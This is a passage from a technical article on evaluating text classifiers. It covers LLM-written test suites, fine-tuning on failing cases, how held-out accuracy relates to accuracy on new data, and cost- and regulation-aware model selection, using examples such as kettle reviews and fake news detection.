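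The most relevant evidence for text classifiers comes from *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), in which six LLMs wrote labelled texts for sentiment, topic and intent classification in eleven languages. The researchers trained a copy of XLM-RoBERTa on each LLM's texts and tested it on the texts of the other five. In 20 of the 33 combinations of task and language, the classifier with the highest average score on these generated tests was also the best on human-labelled data. Picking a classifier at random would find the best one in five or six. On average, the classifier chosen by the generated tests scored only 0.76 F1 points below the best one.

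This supports using test cases from several LLMs, although in the exam-question experiment a mixture sometimes predicted human-test accuracies much less well than a single generator did. The six classifiers in each comparison by Cegin and colleagues shared one architecture and differed only in their training data, so these comparisons don't show that generated tests would correctly rank a linear model against a transformer.

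### Related cases count for less

Paraphrases of one case, like sentences from one template, aren't independent. If n cases come in groups of m versions, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between being right on one version and being right on another. The extended suite by Li and colleagues has 2,825 cases, with about six versions of each original. If ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as 2,825/3.5 = 807 independent cases. The 95% margin of error for logistic regression's 82.44% then grows from 1.4 points to 2.6.

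More paraphrases would add little. With 474 originals and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases cannot exceed 474/0.5 = 948, however many paraphrases each original has.

The originals are also related, because Llama 2 wrote several from each customer review. The suite draws on at most 150 reviews, which gives about 19 texts per review. Even if the correlation within these larger groups were only 0.2, the effective number of texts would be about 620. A tester can calculate a realistic margin of error by drawing random samples of whole reviews, each with all its cases and paraphrases, and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

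### Checks that improve a suite

Some software engineers judge a test suite by neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal structure the test inputs activate. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this measure on transformers. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so coverage is a poor guide to whether a suite will reveal errors. It can help to detect a repetitive suite, however, because it reflected the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups.

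There is better evidence for filtering edited sentences by meaning. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) deleted the word that most influenced a DistilBERT sentiment classifier's prediction, which changed the prediction for 17.57% of sentences. They then used an entailment model to check whether the original and edited sentences followed from each other, and GPT-2 to estimate whether the edit had made the wording less natural. After this filtering, 1.71% remained as failures.

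Human readers confirmed that the entailment filter lets through few bad cases. In a sample from several tasks and types of edit, 179 of the 189 cases it accepted (94.7%) kept their label. But 66 of the 108 cases it rejected also kept their label, so the 1.71% figure is probably too low. The filters also miss some obvious errors. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." Its scores pass both filters, although many readers would call the new sentence negative.

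The editing method matters too. When an LLM replaced or removed the influential word and kept the sentence grammatical, readers found 74% of the results fluent and still correctly labelled, compared with 19% for plain deletion and 9% for inserting a misleading word at random. The LLM edits took about 5 seconds each, including the checks, while the simple ones took 0.2 seconds.

A tester can also correct a suite's score by having a person label a random sample of the cases:

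corrected accuracy = M + (H − L)

Here M is the share of the unchecked cases on which the classifier matches the LLM's label. Among the checked cases, H is the share on which the classifier matches the person's label, and L is the share on which it matches the LLM's label. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It works even if the LLM's errors cluster in certain kinds of text, as long as the checked cases are a random sample and the person's labels are right.

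Whether it's better than using the human labels alone depends on the error rates. The next table assumes 200 checked cases, 1,800 unchecked ones and independent errors.

| True accuracy | Wrong LLM labels | 95% margin, human labels alone | 95% margin, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 96% | 7% | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |

The LLM's labels halve the margin of error for the weaker classifier. They are wrong more often than the stronger classifier is, and the tester gets a more precise result for that classifier by using only the 200 human labels.

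## Experiments that train classifiers on the test cases

A low suite score doesn't show why a classifier fails, even if every label is correct. The classifier might get "not bad" wrong because its training reviews rarely contained the phrase, or because its features can't distinguish "bad" from "not bad". Researchers can often tell these causes apart by training the classifier further on some of the failing cases and testing it again.

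### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start with a model that does well on held-out data but badly on a test suite. They fine-tune it on at most 1,000 cases from the suite and stop when accuracy on the original validation data no longer improves. Then they test the model on other cases from the suite and on the original held-out data.

| Accuracy on the suite | Accuracy on held-out data | Likely cause of the original failure |
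|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the held-out level | Stays the same | The training data lacked such cases |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model or its features can't handle them |
| Usually rises | Falls | The suite conflicts with the original data, or has quirks that the model has now learned |

For logistic regression on single words, algebra can replace the experiment. Take the four kettle opinions "is good", "is not bad", "is bad" and "is not good". Suppose that "good", "bad" and "not" always add g, a and n to the score, and everything else adds b. The correct labels require

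g + b > 0 and a + n + b > 0 for the two positive opinions

a + b < 0 and g + n + b < 0 for the two negative ones

Adding the inequalities in the first line gives g + a + n + 2b > 0, and adding those in the second gives g + a + n + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so the classifier misclassifies at least one of the four opinions, however many examples it trains on. If the same training works after the developer adds word pairs as features, the original features caused the failure.

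Liu and colleagues tried their method on six suites, using two neural networks older than BERT for each. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another in the first five suites, and to answer a question about a passage in the last.

| Suite | Change to the original texts | Suite accuracy after training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the second sentence | Gap almost closes | Stays up |
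| Negation | "and false is not true" after the second sentence | Gap almost closes | Stays up |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Hardly improves | Stays up |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Hardly improves | Stays up |
| Numerical reasoning | New sentences about quantities | Gap closes | Falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closes | Falls |

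One of the networks needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. It also needed only 100 for numerical reasoning, so Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned any arithmetic. They found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" classify 82% of the numerical reasoning suite correctly.

A fix can be just as shallow even if it doesn't lower held-out accuracy. The networks could have closed the negation gap by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true". Ordinary texts don't contain this phrase, so ignoring it would not have changed held-out accuracy, and the networks might still misread "not good".

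The evidence is stronger when added training examples also fix failures on differently worded cases. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) added up to 1,215 examples with altered sentence structure to BERT's training data for the same sentence-pair task. Held-out accuracy stayed at 84%. The researchers then tested BERT on a separate suite with pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. After training on a medium or large set of one type of added example, BERT got every such case right, although the suite's vocabulary differed from that of the added examples. BERT had therefore probably lacked examples rather than the ability to use word order.

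*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered cases about tables. The model improved on such cases but did worse on the original test sets.

### Whether a repair carries over

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth left parts of a suite out of training to measure how far a repair extends. They used the CheckList suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Their training sets were much larger than those used for inoculation. For sentiment, they trained BERT on 89,000 suite cases, more than the 67,000 film-review sentences in its ordinary training data.

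They compared four ways of combining the two kinds of data. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary held-out data, without special training techniques.

| Training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Ordinary data, then the suite | 82.3 | 89.4 | 3.8 |
| Both mixed from the start | 91.3 | 91.9 | 85.5 |
| Ordinary data, then both mixed | 90.8 | 91.8 | 83.4 |

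Training on the suite alone in the second stage ruined the reading model. Some models trained this way answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage or a full stop. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. A sentiment classifier trained only on invariance and directional tests in the second stage marked 95% of ordinary film sentences as negative, although only 47% were. Mixing in ordinary data largely prevented the damage. The 0.9-point loss for sentiment in the last row is four of 436 sentences.

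The next table gives the average percentage of cases passed per test for models trained on ordinary data and then on the mixture. These figures are calculated from the published scores, which combine the pass rate with held-out accuracy. A "test" here is a narrow set of cases within a capability, such as negated positive statements within negation.

| What BERT had trained on | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
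|---|---|---|---|
| No suite cases | 60.5 | 63.2 | 56.3 |
| Other cases from the same tests | 97.2 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| The suite without the test being scored | 89.3 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| The suite without the whole capability | 72.0 | 64.7 | 51.3 |

On all three tasks, BERT passed about 97% of new cases from tests it had trained on. Much of the improvement carried over to new sentiment tests, but hardly any did in reading, where the pass rate for capabilities left out of training was lower than with no suite training. Special techniques didn't change this pattern much. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of technique and training order. When a whole capability was left out, the combined score was significantly better than without suite training in 20 combinations for sentiment, seven for duplicate questions and none for reading. The largest gains were 12.8 points for sentiment, 2.2 for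 duplicate questions and 0.5 for reading.

Training a classifier on one test can worsen its performance on a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A classifier trained only on the first kind of pair may learn that questions with swapped names are always duplicates.

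Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, had already found a similar limit in hate speech detection. BERT classifiers trained on part of HateCheck improved on functionalities and target groups left out of training, but not when a whole class of functionalities was left out. The classifiers also did worse on ordinary tweets. For one tweet that asks for a scholarship, with a space between every letter, the estimated probability of being hateful rose from 2% to 99%. All of HateCheck's deliberately misspelled cases are hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate.

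### Data written to fool the classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier over four rounds on new texts written to fool it, rather than on a finished suite. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets. In each round, trained annotators tried to fool the latest version while watching its answers, and other people checked the annotators' labels. The researchers then trained a new version on the old and new texts. From the second round onwards, half of the new texts were copies of other texts with small edits that reversed the label. The project produced 41,255 texts in total.

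The annotators fooled the first version with 54.7% of their texts and the fourth with 27.7%, even though they had become more skilled by then. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first version to 95% on hateful cases and 93% on harmless ones for the fourth. The second version had already reached 91% on hateful cases but only 67% on harmless ones, so the later rounds also made the classifier less likely to flag harmless text.

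Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck was not a fully independent test. In the second round, they gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck targets similar ones. Twenty-one of their texts also matched HateCheck cases exactly, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. These make up only 0.05% of the data, so the similarity in targeted weaknesses matters more than the duplicates.

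Other results suggest that the HateCheck scores overstate the classifier's performance. The fourth version had a macro F1 of only 76 out of 100 on test texts from the fourth round. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a RoBERTa model trained on the project's data and tested it on four other hate speech datasets, where its average F1 was 75.2.

### Choosing which weaknesses to repair

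More training cases don't help with every weakness. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, therefore estimate the benefit and the harm before anyone writes new cases. They group validation texts that the classifier represents similarly, train it further on half of a group together with the original data, and calculate

gain = accuracy on the rest of the group after training − accuracy before

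harm = accuracy on all validation data before training − accuracy after

They then pick groups with many errors, a positive gain and almost no harm. GPT-3 writes more texts like those in each group, and people label them. The texts that people and the classifier label differently go into the training data.

Twelve people each spent up to 90 minutes on one group. For a BERT sentiment classifier, accuracy on the two hardest groups rose from 81.5% to 83.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. The overall gain is two or three of about 436 sentences, so it mainly shows that the repair did no damage. The choice of groups mattered, since overall sentiment accuracy fell to 93.2% when GPT-3 started from random sentences instead. On sentence pairs, accuracy on the ten hardest groups rose from 60.6% to 64.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.5% to 93.6%.

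The method rejected every grouping of the duplicate questions because the estimated harm was too high. He and colleagues read the data and found inconsistent labels. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. Noisy labels can therefore also cause a repair to fail, and a developer should fix them before blaming the model. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) argues similarly that, for LLMs, even a precise diagnosis may not show which repair to use.

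### Training on cases written by language models

If LLMs write the training cases as well, wrong labels can teach the classifier new errors. In earlier studies, people had edited texts to reverse their hate speech or sexism labels. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) had three language models edit the same originals, then trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source and tested it on several other datasets. Edits by people worked best for hate speech, followed by ChatGPT's. A mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. In samples of 100, ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 42% of its hate speech edits and 14% of its sexism edits.

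*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that training small classifiers on LLM labels made them less accurate and less stable. Combining several models only partly helped, as did filtering.

Zhang and colleagues used eight LLMs to write texts about 34 groups in the voices of many invented speakers. Six models then voted on the labels. A majority of human readers agreed with 87% of the labels in a sample of 400. The researchers further trained existing hate speech classifiers on 67,452 of these texts. The table shows F1 on the LLM-written texts from *HateBench* and the average F1 on three datasets written by people.

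| Classifier | LLM-written: before | After | Human-written: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa from *Learning from the Worst* | 79.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |

The average gain is 8.3 points on LLM-written texts but less than half a point on human-written ones. These classifiers seem to have learned mostly how LLMs write hate speech. But a model with no previous training on the task can learn more from the generated texts. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points on the LLM-written texts and 7.7 on the human-written ones. Generating 10,000 training texts about five groups with eight LLMs instead of one raised another classifier's average F1 by 3.9 points.

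Recent work on repairing LLMs is consistent with what the classifier experiments found about training. *Programming with Data* (2026) mixes new cases based on test failures with some of the original training data. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that the benefit of training on discovered failures increased until about 150 to 200 examples and then faded, possibly because many of the failures were similar.

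### Keeping a separate final test

A suite that a developer has used to repair a classifier can no longer serve as the final test. A randomly held-out part of the suite doesn't work either, because its cases share templates and quirks with the cases used for repair. In the CheckList experiments, such a split gave pass rates of about 97%, while holding out whole capabilities gave 51% to 72%. Even using the suite only to choose between versions of a classifier weakens it as a final test, as happens with validation data.

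The final test should cover whole capabilities that were not used in the repair, and preferably include cases from another author or LLM. Vidgen and colleagues found that a classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work was not in its training data. The final test should also include ordinary held-out data, since a repair can reduce accuracy there.

Researchers could easily extend the study with Llama 2's product reviews to include such an experiment. They could add the 558 cases based on training reviews to the training data for logistic regression and LightGBM, then score both classifiers on the 474 cases based on held-out reviews. If the accuracy gap closed and held-out accuracy did not fall, the training data had probably lacked short sentences or Llama 2's vocabulary. Cases of the same length written by another LLM would help to distinguish these two explanations.

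## Choosing between classifiers with both scores

A developer with several trained classifiers and an unused suite can compare the classifiers by their held-out accuracy and their scores on the suite. The choice is easy if one classifier leads on both scores and costs no more to run. The suite matters when different classifiers lead on the two scores, or when the developer must decide whether a more accurate classifier is worth its extra cost. Both decisions depend on how held-out accuracy relates to accuracy on other texts, which researchers have studied by training large numbers of models.

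### Equal held-out accuracy

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. The runs differed only in the starting values of the small layer added to BERT and the order of the training examples. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs.

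The researchers then ran HANS, a suite in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. Guessing would score 50% on these cases.

| Pair that a classifier should reject | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 76% | 41% |
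| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every run failed on the last kind of pair, so a developer could have found that weakness by testing any single run. On the first two kinds, the result depended heavily on the run. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs fall into two groups. One makes some use of sentence structure, while the other behaves much like a classifier that ignores word order.

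Comparing two methods with one run each is therefore risky. Over all HANS pairs of this type, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 17 points. If each score is averaged over five runs, the standard deviation of the difference is still 7.6 points.

Validation accuracy helps little in picking a good run. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the standard-size BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average run by only 0.09 percentage points on the test set.

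*DACTYL* (2025) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-written text. One network was trained twice, with a different objective each time, and both versions scored 98.4 out of 100 on texts from the same source as the training data. On another collection, one version scored 49.6 and the other 27.3.

### When held-out accuracy predicts the rest

Held-out accuracy can predict accuracy on data from a changed source very well, even across very different models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on images, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each on held-out images and on images from a changed source. Across 1,060 models trained on one popular collection and tested on a reproduction of it, held-out accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new images. Across 162 models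 tested on satellite photos from later years, it explained 98.4%.

These figures refer to accuracies on a stretched scale, on which a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The scale uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Miller and colleagues proved that in a simple setting the relation is approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = k × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

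The setting has two equally common classes, each a round cloud of points. The shift moves the clouds' centres and changes their spread, and k is the ratio of the two changes. The proof also requires that the classifiers contain no information about the direction of the shift. A pretrained model may contain some, so it could lie above the line.

The four classifiers tested by Li and colleagues on Llama 2's cases don't fit one such line. Logistic regression's held-out and suite accuracies give k = 0.75. With that k, the formula predicts suite accuracies of about 90% for BERT and 85% for LightGBM, but they scored 96% and 80%. Pretraining is a plausible reason for BERT's better result.

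The evidence is more mixed for text than for images. The BOSS benchmark covers five language tasks, each with one collection for training and three others for testing. Its sentiment task uses Amazon reviews for training, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that in BOSS, accuracy on familiar sources was positively correlated with accuracy on new ones.

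Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. For 14 common pairs of training and test sources, at least one model was over 90% accurate on texts from the training source and lost no more than 3 points on texts from the test source. The best sentiment classifier also scored 94.5% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion.

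In CheckList, all 19 models were over 89% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, but the lowest accuracy on the suite was 51%. In seven of the 53 tests, no model passed more than 60% of the cases. Larger models usually did better, though the improvement levelled off.

### How both patterns can hold

The models in Miller and colleagues' experiments varied widely in held-out accuracy, whereas the 100 BERT runs were within 1.2 points of each other. Suppose accuracy on new data equals held-out accuracy minus a constant, plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, they explain 96% of the variance in accuracy on new data. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, they explain 3%. Held-out accuracy can therefore separate good classifiers from poor ones but be almost useless for choosing among classifiers with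 similar scores.

The kind of test matters too. Features that work on the training data mostly also work on a new collection of similar texts, but HANS consists partly of cases in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. There were exceptions even among Miller and colleagues' image tests. In one task, models had to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, and those with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% and 95%.

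*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes the patterns that can appear when a developer plots the two accuracies of many models. The last column of the table adds what each pattern implies for choosing a classifier.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | Mild shift | Choose by held-out accuracy |
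| Held-out accuracy is equal, the other varies | The data fit several rules | Choose by the suite |
| Every model does badly on the new data | Severe shift | Collect new training data |
| One accuracy rises as the other falls | A feature that helps on one source misleads on the other | Estimate how common each kind of text is |

Earlier studies had rarely reported the last pattern. Teney and colleagues found it by comparing versions of the same model after different amounts of training. On the tumour images, further training often raised held-out accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy at the new hospital. A developer who always keeps the version with the best validation score would then miss one that is more accurate at the new hospital.

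Wrong training labels can produce the same pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images with a built-in shortcut and very noisy labels. Among models that had memorised all the wrong labels, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on new data. When training stopped earlier, models with higher held-out accuracy did better on new data. The labels were far noisier than in most review data, so this is mainly a reason to stop training before a classifier fits every label.

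One suite can't replace all the others either, because a classifier that does better on one suite than its held-out score predicts may do worse than predicted on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on at most 128 sentence pairs and measured their accuracy on seven other collections during training. They subtracted the accuracy predicted from the model's held-out score at each point in training, then compared the remainders. For the same two collections, the remainders could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another.

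### A reversal in fake news detection

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a text classifier losing its lead. The study uses a popular collection of 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma compared a linear classifier on TF-IDF features with DistilBERT. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on genuine and fake articles.

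| Test articles | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Later dates | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| New topics | 94.8% | 61.3% |
| Short political claims from another collection | 54.1% | 54.9% |

On new topics, DistilBERT marked about 80% of the articles as fake, although only 12% were. A better cut-off would have helped, but DistilBERT also ranked the articles less well than the linear classifier did. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, and DistilBERT's ranking was worse every time.

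The problem did not show up on the validation articles, because they came from the same topics as the training articles. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995 and the linear classifier's was 0.9928. The problem did not show up in the split by date either, probably because the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period. On the political claims, both classifiers were close to guessing, so neither would have been worth using.

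A larger model doesn't always lose more. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that a simple classifier on a language model's unchanged representations achieved 76% of a fine-tuned detector's above-chance ability to recognise text from new AI generators. But when both methods used the same training data, full fine-tuning did better for four of the five networks tested.

### The selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the rule for choosing a model matters. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each containing several sources, such as photos and cartoons. They always kept one source for the final test and compared three rules for picking among 20 settings of each training method:

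1. Choose the highest accuracy on validation images from all the training sources.
2. Leave out each training source in turn, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the sources left out.
3. Choose the highest accuracy on validation images from the final test source.

With ordinary training, average accuracy on the final source was 67.0% under the first rule, 63.8% under the second and 68.9% under the third. The nine training methods differed by only 1.7 points under the first rule, so the choice of rule mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

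The second rule seems closest to real use. Its poor result comes mostly from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where it scored 34.2% against 52.0% for the first rule. Without that dataset, the three rules average 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%.

The third rule requires labels from the place where the developer will use the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it an unfair way to compare methods, because methods for unknown sources are supposed to work without such labels. A shop has no reason to follow that restriction. It can label a few hundred recent reviews, then use some to choose a classifier and the rest for a final check. In Verma's experiment, 50 labelled articles on the new topics would have been enough to reveal DistilBERT's problem, since its plain accuracy on those topics was about 32%, compared with 95% for the linear classifier.

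### A worked decision

Suppose that a share s of the texts in use resembles the suite and the rest resemble the held-out data. Then

expected accuracy = (1 − s) × held-out accuracy + s × suite accuracy

If one classifier leads by d points on held-out data and another leads by g points on the suite, the second has the higher expected accuracy when s, the share of inputs like those in the suite, exceeds d/(d + g). If we treat the new topics in Verma's experiment as the suite, d is 0.83 and g is 33.4, so the linear classifier would be the better choice if more than about 2.4% of articles were on new topics. This figure is rough because Verma trained the classifiers separately for each kind of split.

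In the experiment with Llama 2's cases, BERT beats logistic regression on both scores, so it leads at every value of s, by 3.0 + 6.5s points. Per 1,000 texts, BERT makes 30 fewer errors at s = 0, 43 fewer at s = 0.2 and 95 fewer at s = 1. If the cases are independent, the 95% margins of error on these differences are about 8, 9 and 36.

To estimate s, the shop could read 200 recent reviews and count those that resemble the suite in length and wording. If 40 do, s is 20%, give or take 5.5 points. That uncertainty changes BERT's lead by less than 4 errors per 1,000 texts, so a rough count is good enough.

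The held-out reviews may already contain some texts of this kind, and the formula would count them twice. If these texts make up a share s₀ of the held-out reviews, replacing s with (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀) corrects for this. With s₀ = 5% and s = 20%, the corrected value is 15.8%, and BERT avoids 40 errors per 1,000 texts instead of 43. If s₀ equals s, the corrected value is zero, and the developer can compare the classifiers on held-out accuracy alone.

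The value of the avoided errors depends on what an error costs. In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 reviews a month, and BERT costs $200 a month more than logistic regression because it needs a rented GPU server and some upkeep. The table shows the monthly value of the errors BERT avoids.

| Cost of one error | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $3 | $4.30 | $9.50 | Logistic regression |
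| 50 cents | $150 | $215 | $475 | BERT if s is above 15% |
| $5 | $1,500 | $2,150 | $4,750 | BERT |

The first row could describe a shop that uses the labels only for a monthly chart of customer satisfaction. Logistic regression is the right choice there even if every review resembles the suite's cases. In the last row, each error might mean that an angry customer gets no reply, and held-out accuracy alone justifies BERT. The suite changes the decision only in the middle row.

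Most of BERT's extra cost in this example comes from keeping a server available, since the computation is cheap for both classifiers. Verma's linear classifier processed 3,002 articles a second on one ordinary processor, or a million in under six minutes. At the speed Mathur and colleagues measured for a relative of BERT, a GPU would need about 12 minutes to process the shop's 10,000 reviews. A shop that can wait until night could rent a GPU for those minutes and pay far less than $200.

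DistilBERT may be a good compromise if it runs fast enough on the server the shop already has. At s = 0.2 it avoids about 34 of the 43 errors that BERT avoids. At 50 cents an error, BERT's additional benefit is worth only $43 a month.

### Prompted language models

A developer can include a prompted LLM in the same comparison, using its held-out and suite accuracy. The LLM needs no labelled training data, but testing it still requires labelled texts. On Faraji and colleagues' exam questions, for example, GPT-5 did better than BERT on new datasets but worse on familiar ones. If F1 scores are treated like accuracies, GPT-5 becomes the better choice once the share of questions from a new source reaches somewhere between 25% and 43%.

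The cost of an LLM grows with the number of texts. If the instructions, the review and the answer come to 400 tokens and the provider charges $1 per million tokens, 10,000 reviews a month cost $4, compared with $200 for BERT's server. The costs are equal at 500,000 reviews a month, and above that BERT is cheaper as long as one server can keep up. Prices vary greatly between models and often differ for input and output, so the developer should redo this calculation with the provider's current price list. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can use many times more tokens.

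An LLM behind a commercial service can also change after the developer has chosen it. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, warns that such systems can get worse without anyone noticing when the model or the prompt changes. The developer therefore has to rerun the suite for each new version, which is inexpensive with a few hundred cases. It is also safer if the suite was written by a different LLM from the one being tested, in case an LLM classifies text in its own phrasing more accurately.

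### Separate pass marks

Expected accuracy weights all errors equally, so strong results in one area can offset weak results in another. If one review in 1,000 reports a dangerous fault and a classifier misses all of them, its expected accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Instead of a single score, Liang proposes separate conditions for release, including no critical safety failures in the test suite and no significant decline on protected groups of cases. Liang doesn't test this proposal in an experiment, but the argument against averaging holds without one.

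The kettle shop would first reject every classifier that fails too many cases like "The kettle does not switch off", then compare the expected accuracy and cost of the rest. The shop has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to lower the mark for a classifier it already prefers.

A classifier has to pass 299 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of texts like these. For a limit of 0.1%, it has to pass 2,995.

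A strict test also rejects many good classifiers. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 cases. With 1,000 cases, the shop can allow up to four errors and still be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The same classifier's chance of passing then rises to 44%.

The shop should set few pass marks, because each one raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a classifier. A classifier with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 unrelated tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all. If no classifier meets an important pass mark, the shop can add a keyword rule that sends possible safety complaints to a person. It should then test the classifier and the rule together.

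### What regulators ask for

Banks and suppliers of high-risk systems also have to satisfy regulators, who look at more than held-out accuracy. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance for banks, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to check that a model is accurate and stable, examine how it behaves over a range of inputs, and identify situations in which it becomes unreliable. They also wanted people independent of the developers to challenge the model, and banks to keep monitoring it in use.

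The guidance in the 2011 letter didn't mention behavioural suites for text, but a suite is a natural way to test a classifier on a range of inputs. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that they could match the amount of validation to their own risks. A bank choosing a classifier should use its regulator's latest guidance rather than that letter.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no minimum score. The supplier's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The article would cover a classifier that screens job applications, for example, but not normally one that sorts kettle reviews.

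As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Suppliers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.
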